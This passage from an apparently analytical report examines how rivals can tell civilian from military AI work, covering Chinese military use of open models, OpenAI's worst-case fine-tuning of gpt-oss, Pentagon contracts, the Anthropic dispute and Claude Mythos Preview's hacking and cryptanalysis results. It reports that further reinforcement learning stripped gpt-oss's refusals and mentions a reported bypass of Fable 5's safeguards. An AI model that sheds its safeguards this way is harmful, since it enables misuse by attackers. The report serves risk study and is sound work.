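Other Chinese work went beyond answering questions. Cheung describes researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state-owned defense company, who used Llama 2 to choose a general strategy for jamming enemy radar in simulated air combat while smaller programs made the rapid adjustments. The combination raised scores in the simulation by 25 to 31%, but it might not work against real radar. A year after ChatBIT, RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), a commentary from a Singaporean school of international studies, complained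 that global AI governance still paid little attention to the military use of open models.

Armies don't always need a large model to start from. Gupta and Reddie (2026) point out in *The LLM Mirage* that Ukraine uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on modest hardware. They also describe a dataset of Chinese origin for training models to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. An observer who watched only large training runs would miss such projects too.

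### How far OpenAI could push its own open model

OpenAI ran a much more thorough test in 2025, while deciding whether to release its gpt-oss models for anyone to download. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the larger of the two models. They assumed the attacker couldn't build such a model from scratch but could spend at least $1 million on further training. A million dollars is nearly a quarter of the original training cost. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports 2.1 million H100-hours for the larger model, or $4.2 million at the same $2 an hour.

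The model's built-in restrictions were easy to remove. After some further reinforcement learning, it refused almost no dangerous requests and kept its general abilities.

Additional training and a web browser improved the model's scores on many biology tests, partly because it had stopped refusing to answer. It scored one point higher than o3, a stronger closed model from OpenAI, on one of OpenAI's tests and lower on the rest. On tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it roughly matched o3 on average and beat a version of DeepSeek-R1 by three to five points. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

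The cybersecurity results were weaker. The team trained the model on 264 problems from hacking competitions, but its score on professional-level problems rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. In simulated computer networks, which require a long series of steps, neither model succeeded without hints. None of the team's other methods added more than four percentage points. Most of the failures had little to do with hacking. The model misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early.

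OpenAI concluded that the model had not reached its "High" risk level in either field. In biology, a model at that level can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI was judging its own product, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their specialist datasets were small and their tools simple. But they used OpenAI's best training methods, so the study is a reasonable guide to what a government could have achieved with a leading developer's help.

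These results suggest that late training is better at improving a model's existing abilities than at creating new ones. This offers limited reassurance, because companies already want to fix the weaknesses that held the model back in cybersecurity. Their customers need programming assistants that can finish long tasks. Open models have also improved greatly since August 2025, so a government that adapted one today would start with a much better model.

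### What the low price leaves out

Fine-tuning is cheap only if the right data exists. R1 improved from 42% to 49% on a standard test of real software engineering, much less than it improved at programming contests, and DeepSeek blamed a shortage of suitable training data. Military data is scarcer. Cheung reports that Chinese military researchers consider Llama's general training data a serious limitation and have turned to classified documents, operational data and feedback from military personnel. Governments have secret data that companies lack, but even secret records of past wars can't show what would have happened under a different plan. Data may be less of a limitation for surveillance. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that commercial models already contain a great deal of personal information, which developers collect from the internet or buy from data brokers.

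Testing may take longer than training. After 36 hours of fine-tuning, the Olmo team needed about 12 hours to evaluate the results and prepare the model for the next stage, but it had ready-made tests with known answers. No such tests exist for a plan to coerce a rival state. A government that intended to rely on such a plan would presumably want months of trials, and it would also have to connect the model to its own networks. Armed forces that already buy commercial models openly will have done some of that integration.

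### Why late training may become easier to see

Reinforcement learning uses much more computation per example than ordinary fine-tuning, because the model has to write its own answers before software can score them. In one DeepSeek experiment, a model wrote 16 answers of up to 32,768 tokens to each question, so a single question could take about half a million tokens.

The best split of computation between pre-training and reinforcement learning seems to depend on the total amount. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes experiments that varied the split while holding the total fixed. The best share for reinforcement learning was 5% when the total was small and rose to 32% as the total grew. The model in these experiments had 20 million weights, less than a thousandth as many as Olmo, so the result may not hold for frontier models. Olmo's later training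 took about 22% of its chip-hours, compared with 5% for R1, but two models from different developers don't establish a trend.

If frontier developers did spend a third of their computation on reinforcement learning, late training would be hard to miss. A company that pre-trained a model for three months would need the same cluster for about another six weeks. But an observer still wouldn't know what the model was learning. Companies have their own reasons to do a lot of reinforcement learning in mathematics and programming, and a model writing practice answers does much the same computation as one serving customers. The extra computation would be a useful clue mainly when a strategic capability needed a lot of practice at something no customer wanted.

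### Warning time

An intelligence service's warning time is roughly the time a rival needs to finish a change minus the time the service needs to notice and understand it. If the service needs 30 days, it would have learned of Olmo's base model 17 days before it was finished, of the extended reinforcement learning nine days after it ended, and of the 36-hour fine-tuning run about four weeks after it ended. Testing and integration might restore some of the warning, but only if the service could see them.

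*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) is a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to frontier AI development. Barnett and Scher consider a world in which states restrain one another by threatening sabotage, and think it would be stable only if rivals could see a great deal of each other's work. They expect visibility to be high at present, because frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but warn that this could change. Their reasoning applies well to pre-training, but much less well to a small training run on a model that already exists.

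Sabotage also achieves less once a model has been trained. During pre-training, it has a large target and can set a rival back by weeks or months. Afterwards, the owner can keep spare copies of the model. The larger gpt-oss model, for example, takes up only about 65 gigabytes. Destroying a data center would still matter if the rival needed to run many copies at once, as it would for automated AI research, but the data center might also be serving millions of ordinary customers.

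A state that relies on sabotage therefore has good reason to act early, during pre-training. At that stage the rival government may not yet have decided to use the model for anything except business, so there may be no strategic purpose for even a very good spy to discover.

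## How far have commercial and military AI already merged?

An intelligence service that can't observe a government's purpose can still study how much AI companies sell to the armed forces and whether they could refuse an order from the state. In *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, a master's thesis at Oxford, Kot (2025) argues that distinguishability depends on these ties between companies and the state as well as on the technology. A government can worry much more about a technology in one country than about the same technology in another. Taiwan has long dominated the manufacture of advanced chips, for example, but the United States worries less about that than about China's technological rise.

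Kot focuses on two features of a country's political economy: how far private firms are subordinate to the state, and how interwoven its civilian and military industries are. A government can press a subordinate firm to divert its products to military use. Where the two industries share factories, staff and suppliers, a civilian advance is likely to reach the military even if nobody orders the transfer.

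### Chinese policy since the 1990s

In the 1980s and 1990s, China's leaders wanted the country's oversized defense industry to earn money in civilian markets. By the end of the 1990s, civilian goods made up more than 80% of the industry's output. Some of the new businesses kept their military ties. China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned conglomerate, behaved in many ways like an ordinary company and formed partnerships with IBM, Cisco and others. In 2005, one of its research institutes set up a joint venture with Harris, an American defense contractor. The venture reportedly made military-grade communications switches, among other products.

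Meanwhile, Chinese private firms were becoming more independent. The Communist Party began admitting private entrepreneurs in 2002, and foreign investors took large stakes in Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. Kot thinks Western observers read too much into these changes, because the party never gave up its main means of controlling the economy.

By the 2000s, China's civilian companies were ahead of its defense industry in many technologies, so the army began seeking their help. President Hu Jintao introduced the phrase "military-civil fusion" in 2007, and under Xi Jinping it became a national strategy in 2016, with a central commission to direct it from 2017. The strategy is for defense firms to keep selling to civilians, for civilian firms to bid for defense work, and for both to share money, staff, facilities and information. China's 2017 AI plan likewise calls for technology to move in both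 directions between the two sectors.

The strategy was ambitious, but participation was low at first. Official Chinese sources reported that in 2016 fewer than 3.5% of the relevant civilian enterprises took part in military development and production.

Xi also tightened state control over private firms. A 2017 law requires organisations and citizens to assist national intelligence work, and Kot notes that private companies have little legal recourse against such demands. Since 2018 all companies listed on Chinese exchanges have had to set up party cells. State bodies have bought "golden shares", tiny stakes with unusual powers. A 1% stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary let the internet regulator appoint a director, who reportedly has a veto over what appears on the company's video app.

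### The growth of the Entity List

After the Tiananmen killings of 1989, the United States stopped selling arms to China but kept selling dual-use technology to civilian buyers there. This policy worked only if officials could tell civilian buyers from military ones. One of their tools was the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which Americans may not freely export controlled technology. The Commerce Department created it in 1997 to keep technology out of programmes for weapons of mass destruction, and widened it in 2007 to cover other threats to national security.

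The number of Chinese organisations on the list grew almost sixfold after the Trump administration added Huawei in May 2019, reaching 1,065 by April 2025. Russia had 1,083, and the United Arab Emirates was third with 185. Kot used a language model to sort the Chinese listings by the government's stated reason, so the categories are approximate.

| Reason for listing | May 2019 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
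| Military use in China | 132 | 712 |
| Diversion to Russia | 2 | 132 |
| Diversion elsewhere | 48 | 139 |
| Human rights | 0 | 76 |

Military use accounts for about two-thirds of the increase. In October 2022 the United States went further and restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to all buyers in China. Kot sees this as the point when American officials stopped trying to separate good customers from bad ones.

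The US Entity List is a poor guide to which AI companies work with the Chinese army. Kot's table of 19 major Chinese technology organisations shows 14 of them on the list in spring 2025, but the US government listed six of those on human rights grounds, such as helping with surveillance in Xinjiang. Zhipu, which develops language models, was listed for aiding military modernisation. Alibaba's cloud business, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek were not listed, although they made some of China's best-known models.

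Several firms have contested American allegations in court. Xiaomi, which makes smartphones, and Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, sued after the Pentagon put them on a separate list of Chinese military companies. The Pentagon removed both before a final judgment, though it soon put Hesai back. Some analysts suspected that it removed them to avoid disclosing classified intelligence. If so, outsiders can't tell whether the original evidence was weak or merely secret.

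Kot acknowledges that the theory rests on a single case, American policy towards China, and leaves out how China sees the United States. Kot also acknowledges that hostility alone might explain the pattern, because a government that already fears a rival will both restrict trade and suspect the rival's companies. This objection has some support from the 1980s, when the United States sold China torpedoes and equipment for making artillery shells because both countries feared the Soviet Union, and few American officials cared whether a buyer was civilian. Kot would like to compare two periods with equal hostility and different distinguishability, but doubts that such periods exist.

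### Who sells AI to the Chinese armed forces

Chinese military buyers publish many of their contracts, so researchers can check how far commercial and military AI have merged there. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), of the Georgetown University research centre CSET, collected 2,857 notices of AI-related awards from 2023 and 2024 for *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*. They found 1,560 winning organisations and examined the 338 that had won at least two contracts. Nearly three-quarters of these were "nontraditional vendors", companies outside the established defence industry that reported no state ownership.

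Army Recognition, a defense news site, reports that these vendors won 764 contracts but that state-owned conglomerates and their institutes still dominate by contract value. An earlier CSET study, which Kot cites, found that private companies made up about 61% of the identifiable suppliers in 343 AI contracts from 2020. Most were young and small, with less than $1 million in registered capital.

The Decoder describes a separate study of thousands of procurement documents, which found many projects with short deadlines, suited to cheap and rapid testing. The government uses subsidies and tax breaks to encourage civilian firms to adapt their products for the army. Some of the planned systems would track foreign news and try to predict social unrest abroad.

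China's army can use commercial AI without dealing directly with the companies that train the country's best models. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so the army can use them without buying anything from DeepSeek. A private firm called 100 Trust, which has clearance for classified work, has won some of the army's largest contracts for installing them. A foreign analyst who searched the award notices for DeepSeek's name could easily conclude that the company had no military role.

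China has also begun to treat some of its AI as too sensitive to export freely. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not accessing them through websites or apps, and it exempts technology that is already public. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse. The United States similarly presents its own controls as a limit on China's military, not its economy.

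### The Pentagon and the American labs

In June 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million. A month later it announced contracts with the same ceiling for three other frontier AI developers, Anthropic, Google and xAI (Breaking Defense, 2025). The stated purpose was to develop "agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas", as quoted in Intelligence Community News' *CDAO partners with frontier AI companies*. This means AI systems would carry out multi-step tasks for the armed forces, but the announcement didn't say which tasks. Fortune (2025) also noted how little detail the Pentagon gave.

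The companies were open about the contracts. Google announced its contract the day it was awarded, in a post by Kelly (2025), an executive in its public sector business. Seven years earlier, Google had withdrawn from a Pentagon AI project called Maven after its employees protested.

Even if the Pentagon spent all $800 million, the contracts would equal less than 1% of private investment in American AI in 2024. The Pentagon is mostly buying access to what companies would have built anyway, so a foreign analyst shouldn't infer from these sums that it is paying for frontier training or deciding how companies do it.

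In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, ordered the military to become an "AI-first" force. Its strategy memorandum sets up seven projects, including one for AI agents to support decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" and another to give leading commercial models to three million military and civilian staff. Officials must deploy new models within 30 days of their public release and put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services within 180 days. The department also says it will draw on the "hundreds of billions" that private investors are putting into AI.

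The 30-day rule would strengthen the link between civilian and military capability that Hickey thought weak in 2024. If the Pentagon meets its target, the armed forces will benefit from improvements in commercial models within about a month, at least for work that doesn't need special equipment. The memorandum describes the goal as "Military AI Dominance", which is close to an open declaration of strategic purpose. But the goal covers the armed forces' use of every supplier's products, so it gives a rival no reason to worry about one company's next training run more than another's.

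### The dispute over Anthropic's terms

The Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use led to a public dispute with Anthropic, the maker of Claude. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

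In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing surveillance law hadn't anticipated what AI could do. At a meeting on 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, replied that other suppliers raised no such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise the Pentagon would either label it a supply chain risk and bar it from defense work, or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions.

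Anthropic refused, and the government designated it a supply chain risk, a label it had never before given to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Courts have since disagreed about the designation. On 27 August the district court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The government had argued that it could no longer trust the company to protect the integrity of its models.

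On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law. The majority found "ample support" for the label, and one judge dissented (Stanciuc 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority also held that balancing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the court had not decided whether to do so as of 20 November (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

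A foreign government could take the dispute as evidence for either side of Kot's first question. Anthropic, an American company, refused its own defense ministry, argued its case in the press and won in one court. But the government threatened to compel the company, then tried to cut it off from every defense contractor, and in June used export controls to make it temporarily withdraw two models. Unlike a Chinese company, Anthropic could appeal to independent judges. Even so, an analyst in Beijing might reasonably doubt that American labs could hold out against a determined president in a crisis.

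According to the court record, Anthropic's limits on military use are purely contractual. The company cannot enforce them through the software or directly see what the Pentagon does with Claude. A monitoring tool in Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores. A foreign analyst therefore won't learn how the Pentagon uses Claude by studying Anthropic.

### Claude in the Iran war

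The day after Hegseth's deadline expired, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, which the software company Palantir now supplies, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven combines intelligence from many sources and helps commanders choose targets. It reportedly ran Claude at the time. The government had just announced that it would stop using Anthropic's products, but the Pentagon required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while the department found replacements.

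One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the town of Minab. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The military has confirmed that it used "advanced AI tools" in the conflict and says that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News. In June, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also said that humans make the final decisions, and admitted that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. That fits the court's finding that Anthropic can't see how the Pentagon uses its models.

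If the reports are right, the use of Claude in Maven is the clearest case so far of a general-purpose commercial model in combat. But outsiders learned of it from journalists, and only after the war had started.

### What a rival can infer from a contract

A defense contract is evidence that a company is part of a strategic project only if companies in such projects are more likely to have one than other companies are. Suppose an analyst believes that one leading lab in ten is secretly part of such a project, and that every lab in a project has a defense contract. If only a tenth of the ordinary labs also have contracts, then learning that a lab has one raises the probability that it is in a project from 10% to about 53%. If all the ordinary labs have contracts, the probability stays at 10%. The American awards of 2025 moved the leading labs most of the way from the first situation to the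 second. A government that wanted commercial cover might also keep its chosen company away from defense contracts.

American analysts also struggle to tell which Chinese firms work for the army. Under Chinese doctrine, every civilian firm should be available to the army, but the award notices list many small vendors and show few signs of the leading labs. Analysts who rely on the doctrine will suspect every firm, while the notices leave out firms whose models reach the army through intermediaries. The October 2022 US export controls treated the whole country as suspect, which may have weakened Chinese companies' incentive to stay out of military work, since they lose access to the best chips either way.

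China may never have expected American companies to be independent of their government. Kot leaves this question for further research but points out that Marxist theory rejects the separation of political and economic power, and that Chinese strategists modelled military-civil fusion partly on the American defense industry. Some scholars think the American system is more deeply integrated than China's. If Chinese leaders agree, the 2025 contracts will have confirmed their existing view.

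Open contracts arguably still make matters clearer than secret ties would. Because the Pentagon announced its suppliers and Anthropic fought over its terms in court, anyone can read which uses the company allowed, which two it refused, and that the Pentagon would not accept a written ban on either. Analysts can notice when such terms change. China's award notices help in the same way, and the CSET studies would have been impossible without them. If a government hid its arrangements, its rivals would have nothing to compare from one year to the next and might assume the worst.

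This argument is strongest for routine military adoption, such as buying software for logistics or intelligence analysis, and weaker for the most sensitive work on either side. The Pentagon's January memorandum refers to projects in a classified annex, and Kot expects China to reserve its sensitive contracts for firms with security clearance. If the Pentagon puts the same "any lawful use" language into every contract, published terms will also no longer show what any particular company has agreed to do.

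Automated AI research, the capability that rivals may fear most, could happen without a military contract, because no defense ministry has to order or pay for it. The government may take an interest only once the results arrive.

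## What if nobody intended the dangerous capability?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find unknown flaws in widely used software and write programs to exploit them. Anthropic said it had not trained the model to do this. If that is right, spying on every meeting at the company would have revealed no plan to build a cyberweapon, but foreign governments would still have had reason to worry.

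### Why better programming makes a better attacker

An engineer who repairs a security flaw and a hacker who uses one both start by reading the code, guessing where it might fail, running the program to test the guess and interpreting the result. The hacker then has to write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to gain some control over the machine, and this usually takes several steps that each depend on the last. A company that trains a model to read code, reason about it and work for hours without losing track of the task is teaching it most of what an attacker needs.

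The ability to finish long tasks matters especially, because small gains in reliability at each step compound. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model completes each one with the same probability p, without retrying. Its chance of completing the whole attack is p³², which is about 3% when p is 90% and about 38% when p is 97%. Customers would see a somewhat more reliable assistant, while its success rate as an attacker rose more than tenfold. In real attacks a model can retry, and some steps are much harder than others, but a modest general improvement can still produce a sudden jump in one ability.

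Developers can't detect such a jump from the model's average error in predicting text, which they watch during pre-training. That error doesn't show which tasks the model has just become able to finish, so they have to test it on the tasks. According to Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, early signs in training suggested very strong general abilities, and the company reviewed the model's behaviour for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely on 24 February, a precaution it had never taken before. Further testing revealed how good the model was at hacking.

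### What the tests found

Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, almost never managed to write an exploit on its own. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find serious flaws overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. Other teams that built or ran harder tests got similar results.

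| Test | Source | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for known Firefox flaws | Carlini and colleagues | 2 | 181 |
| Complete takeovers in about 7,000 runs on open-source software | Carlini and colleagues | 0 | 10 |
| Exploits of the intended flaw, out of 898 | Cheng and colleagues | 15 | 157 |
| Average steps completed in a 32-step simulated attack | AI Security Institute | 16 | 22 |
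| Full completions of that attack | AI Security Institute | 0 | 3 of 10 |

The simulated attack comes from a test by the British government's AI Security Institute, described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The institute estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. The Firefox test also left out some of the browser's usual protections. Still, Epoch AI, which had no part in building the model, gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and also concluded that the model was a major advance in writing exploits.

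None of these numbers is an upper limit on the model's abilities. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that when Anthropic announced the model, no public benchmark of exploit writing was hard enough to measure it. The British testers found that its performance was still improving when it reached their limit on computation. It got stuck on their second simulated network in April but completed it in 3 of 10 attempts in May, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Anthropic also reports in its system card that it discovered oversights late in its own evaluations that could have led it to underestimate the model.

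"We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities," Carlini and colleagues write. They attribute the capabilities to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Outsiders can't check this because the training data is private. The claim is also narrow, because Anthropic certainly trained the model to program and regularly measured how well its models could hack. The company may not have expected such a large jump, but it must have expected some improvement in hacking. Still, OpenAI's 2025 experiment with its own open model supports the explanation, because general weaknesses caused most of that model's failures at hacking. A model that overcame those weaknesses should get better at hacking without practicing it.

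### A restricted release

Anthropic decided not to sell Mythos Preview to the public. Instead, it gave the model to eleven large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software, with up to $100 million in free use, so they could find and repair flaws before other developers' models could find the same ones (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

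Anthropic could restrict access to the model, but it couldn't easily remove the model's ability to attack software and keep the product, because the model uses the same skills to repair software. Its later public models rely on safeguards that block dangerous requests from customers. But during development Anthropic also keeps a "helpful only" version without safeguards, so a foreign analyst who tests the public product learns little about what the company, or a government with the company's help, could do.

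### The attack on HAWK

Mythos Preview's ability to break cryptography became known months after its ability to hack. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a mathematical method for proving that a message is genuine. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), an international team designed HAWK to withstand future quantum computers, and it was a candidate for a new US standard. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

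HAWK's security depends on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. To break it, an attacker has to work out how two descriptions of a lattice correspond. Mathematicians had already proved that an attacker could do this by efficiently finding a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice, but nobody knew whether HAWK's lattice had such a symmetry within reach. Anthropic reports in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that Mythos Preview found one. Two copies of the model worked on the idea. One dismissed it too early, but the other worked out how to use it and eventually persuaded the first.

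The attack halves the effective key size. For the smallest version of HAWK, it reduces the expected number of operations needed to recover a secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, about 67 million times fewer. Larger keys are still impractical to break, and nobody was using HAWK yet. Its designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack, according to PostQuantum.com. The effort took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing. The researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices, and mostly advised the model on managing the project.

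A second project shows how easily a developer can miss an ability of this kind. Another Anthropic researcher asked the model to improve the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for keeping data secret. At first the model made no attempt and responded that improvement was impossible. The researcher told it several times to look for something worth publishing, and three days after the last of these messages it produced the key idea for an attack 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones. If the researcher had accepted the first answer, Anthropic would have recorded a failure. Two researchers then spent nearly a month checking the result, so for some weeks Anthropic did not know whether the discovery was real.

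### The American government steps in

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI developers to give the government access to "covered frontier models" up to 30 days before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). The National Security Agency is to run classified tests (Ropes & Gray, 2026). The order provides for assessing a model's abilities, regardless of its developer's aims.

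Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a much less targeted restriction. Its letter to Anthropic barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign staff, from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was a public product with safeguards against hacking. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody.

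Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had heard of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said the method had found only minor flaws, which other public models could also find, and that applying the same standard to every developer would stop them all from releasing new models.

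Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. The first is a law that lets the department control emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets it require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Both concern what the technology can do and who might obtain it, so the department could act without deciding that Anthropic meant harm.

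The government may have issued the directive against Anthropic because it disliked the company. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes speculation that the government was singling the company out. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary and says it is hard to tell safety concerns from an attempt to crush a company the administration disliked. But dislike of Anthropic can't explain why OpenAI, which had no such quarrel with the government, limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request on 26 June.

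The same day, the department let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards, and access returned on 1 July. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, the department reserved the right in its letter to reimpose the controls "should circumstances change", but gave no criteria for doing so. In early August the administration reportedly finished its testing framework but kept it secret. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. The framework leaves out open models, and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) points out that a system based on cooperation with developers was never going to reach Chinese labs.

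### How other governments responded

European officials reacted to Mythos Preview within days of its announcement. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, said it "could be really bad" in the wrong hands, according to PYMNTS's *Global Finance Chiefs Call for Mythos Information Sharing*. But they mostly wanted to use it. Several American banks had the model, while European banks didn't. In late April Germany's central bank called on the European Union to demand access, arguing that banks couldn't otherwise test their systems against an attacker who had it (The Next Web). British regulators and the Treasury held talks with banks, and India's central bank consulted regulators abroad. In May Anthropic agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, while European banks were still waiting for access, according to Payment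 Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026).

The June order made their position worse. Fortune (2026) reported that it confirmed European fears of an American "kill switch" and revived calls for "sovereign AI", meaning models and data centers that a country controls for itself. European officials objected that another government could decide, in an afternoon, which foreigners were allowed to use the model, though they hadn't accused Anthropic of planning to harm them. A military rival would have less hope than these friendly governments of getting access by asking.

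### Threats against an accident

If China's leaders had read every internal document at Anthropic in early 2026 and believed the company's account completely, they would still have faced an American model that could find flaws in software China depends on. Someone could steal the model, the company could change its policy, or the American government could demand it. An honest developer with a strong safety record lowers some of these risks, but it can't make promises for the government that regulates it.

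A threat of sabotage doesn't help much either, because it works by changing somebody's decision. Suppose a training run is worth B to its developer, who thinks there is a probability q that it will produce an ability a rival would punish, at a cost of S. The threat deters the run only if

qS > B

If the run is worth $10 billion and the developer puts q at 5%, the punishment has to cost the developer more than $200 billion to deter it. If the developer hasn't thought of the ability, q is zero and no punishment is large enough. The rival would have to carry out its threat against people who didn't know they were taking the risk. A threat tied to test results could also discourage developers from testing, or at least from publishing the results. Foreign banks and regulators learned how good Mythos Preview was largely because Anthropic told them.

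Once an ability exists, though, somebody has to decide what to do with it. Anthropic gave the American government an advance copy of its HAWK attack. It had also told HAWK's designers in June, and the scheme protected nobody's data, so the government had little to gain from secrecy. If the flaw had been in a cipher that a rival's army used, officials would have had to choose between getting it repaired and exploiting it. Anthropic raises a version of this problem in its account but doesn't answer it. A government in that position would form its strategic purpose only after the company had finished the work.

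### Is further scaling a choice?

Anthropic's account of the dangerous capability as an accident is much more convincing for the first model than for the next. In April Carlini and colleagues saw no reason to expect that the hacking ability of language models would level off. In May Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos to be widely available within six to twelve months. The system card calls it "alarming" that the industry seems to be moving quickly towards superhuman systems without stronger safety mechanisms. Yet by mid-June Anthropic had released two more advanced models, and its competitors had not stopped either. Developers who continue after such warnings can hardly call the next dangerous capability an accident.

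This seems right as a judgement of responsibility. Developers now know that general training produces dangerous abilities, even if they can't predict which ones, so q in the calculation above is no longer close to zero. But expecting a dangerous by-product is different from wanting it. A company can keep scaling because customers pay for better programming assistants and because its competitors won't wait. *Project Glasswing* gives a foreign reader some grounds for suspecting intent, since it cites these abilities as another reason the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead". That sentence could be a sales pitch to Washington or a sincere strategic aim, and the training would look the same either way.

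The reply also makes the threat much broader. If the punishable choice is to continue scaling, a rival has to threaten every frontier developer, including those that have only sold software, and its own companies are making the same choice. It would be more reasonable to aim threats at later decisions, such as whether to release a dangerous model, whom to share it with and whether to use it in an attack. People make those decisions deliberately, so a threat could influence them. But the rival has to learn about the capability in time. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for six weeks when the company announced it, and until then a foreign government without a source inside the company would have had nothing to respond to.

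## How have space launchers served as cover for ballistic missiles?

A satellite launch is almost impossible to hide. Early-warning satellites detect the engines' heat, and ships and aircraft need notice of where the spent stages will fall. When North Korea and Iran began launching satellites, their rivals could watch the rockets fly but disagreed about their purpose. Many suspected that the satellites were an excuse to develop an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a missile with a range of more than 5,500 kilometres.

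### What a launcher and a missile have in common

Satellite launchers and long-range missiles both need powerful engines, light but strong bodies and accurate navigation. Both also drop their empty stages in flight, so that the remaining engines have less weight to push. They even need similar speeds. A warhead coasts for most of its journey, so its range depends mainly on how fast it is moving when the engines stop. Ignoring air resistance and the Earth's rotation, the lowest speed that will carry it a distance d is

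v = √[(2GM/R) × s/(1 + s)], where s = sin(d/2R)

G is the gravitational constant, and M and R are the Earth's mass and radius. For a range of 10,000 kilometres, v is about 7.2 kilometres per second. A satellite orbiting at a height of 300 kilometres travels at about 7.7 kilometres per second, so a rocket that can put an object into orbit is powerful enough to send the same weight to another continent.

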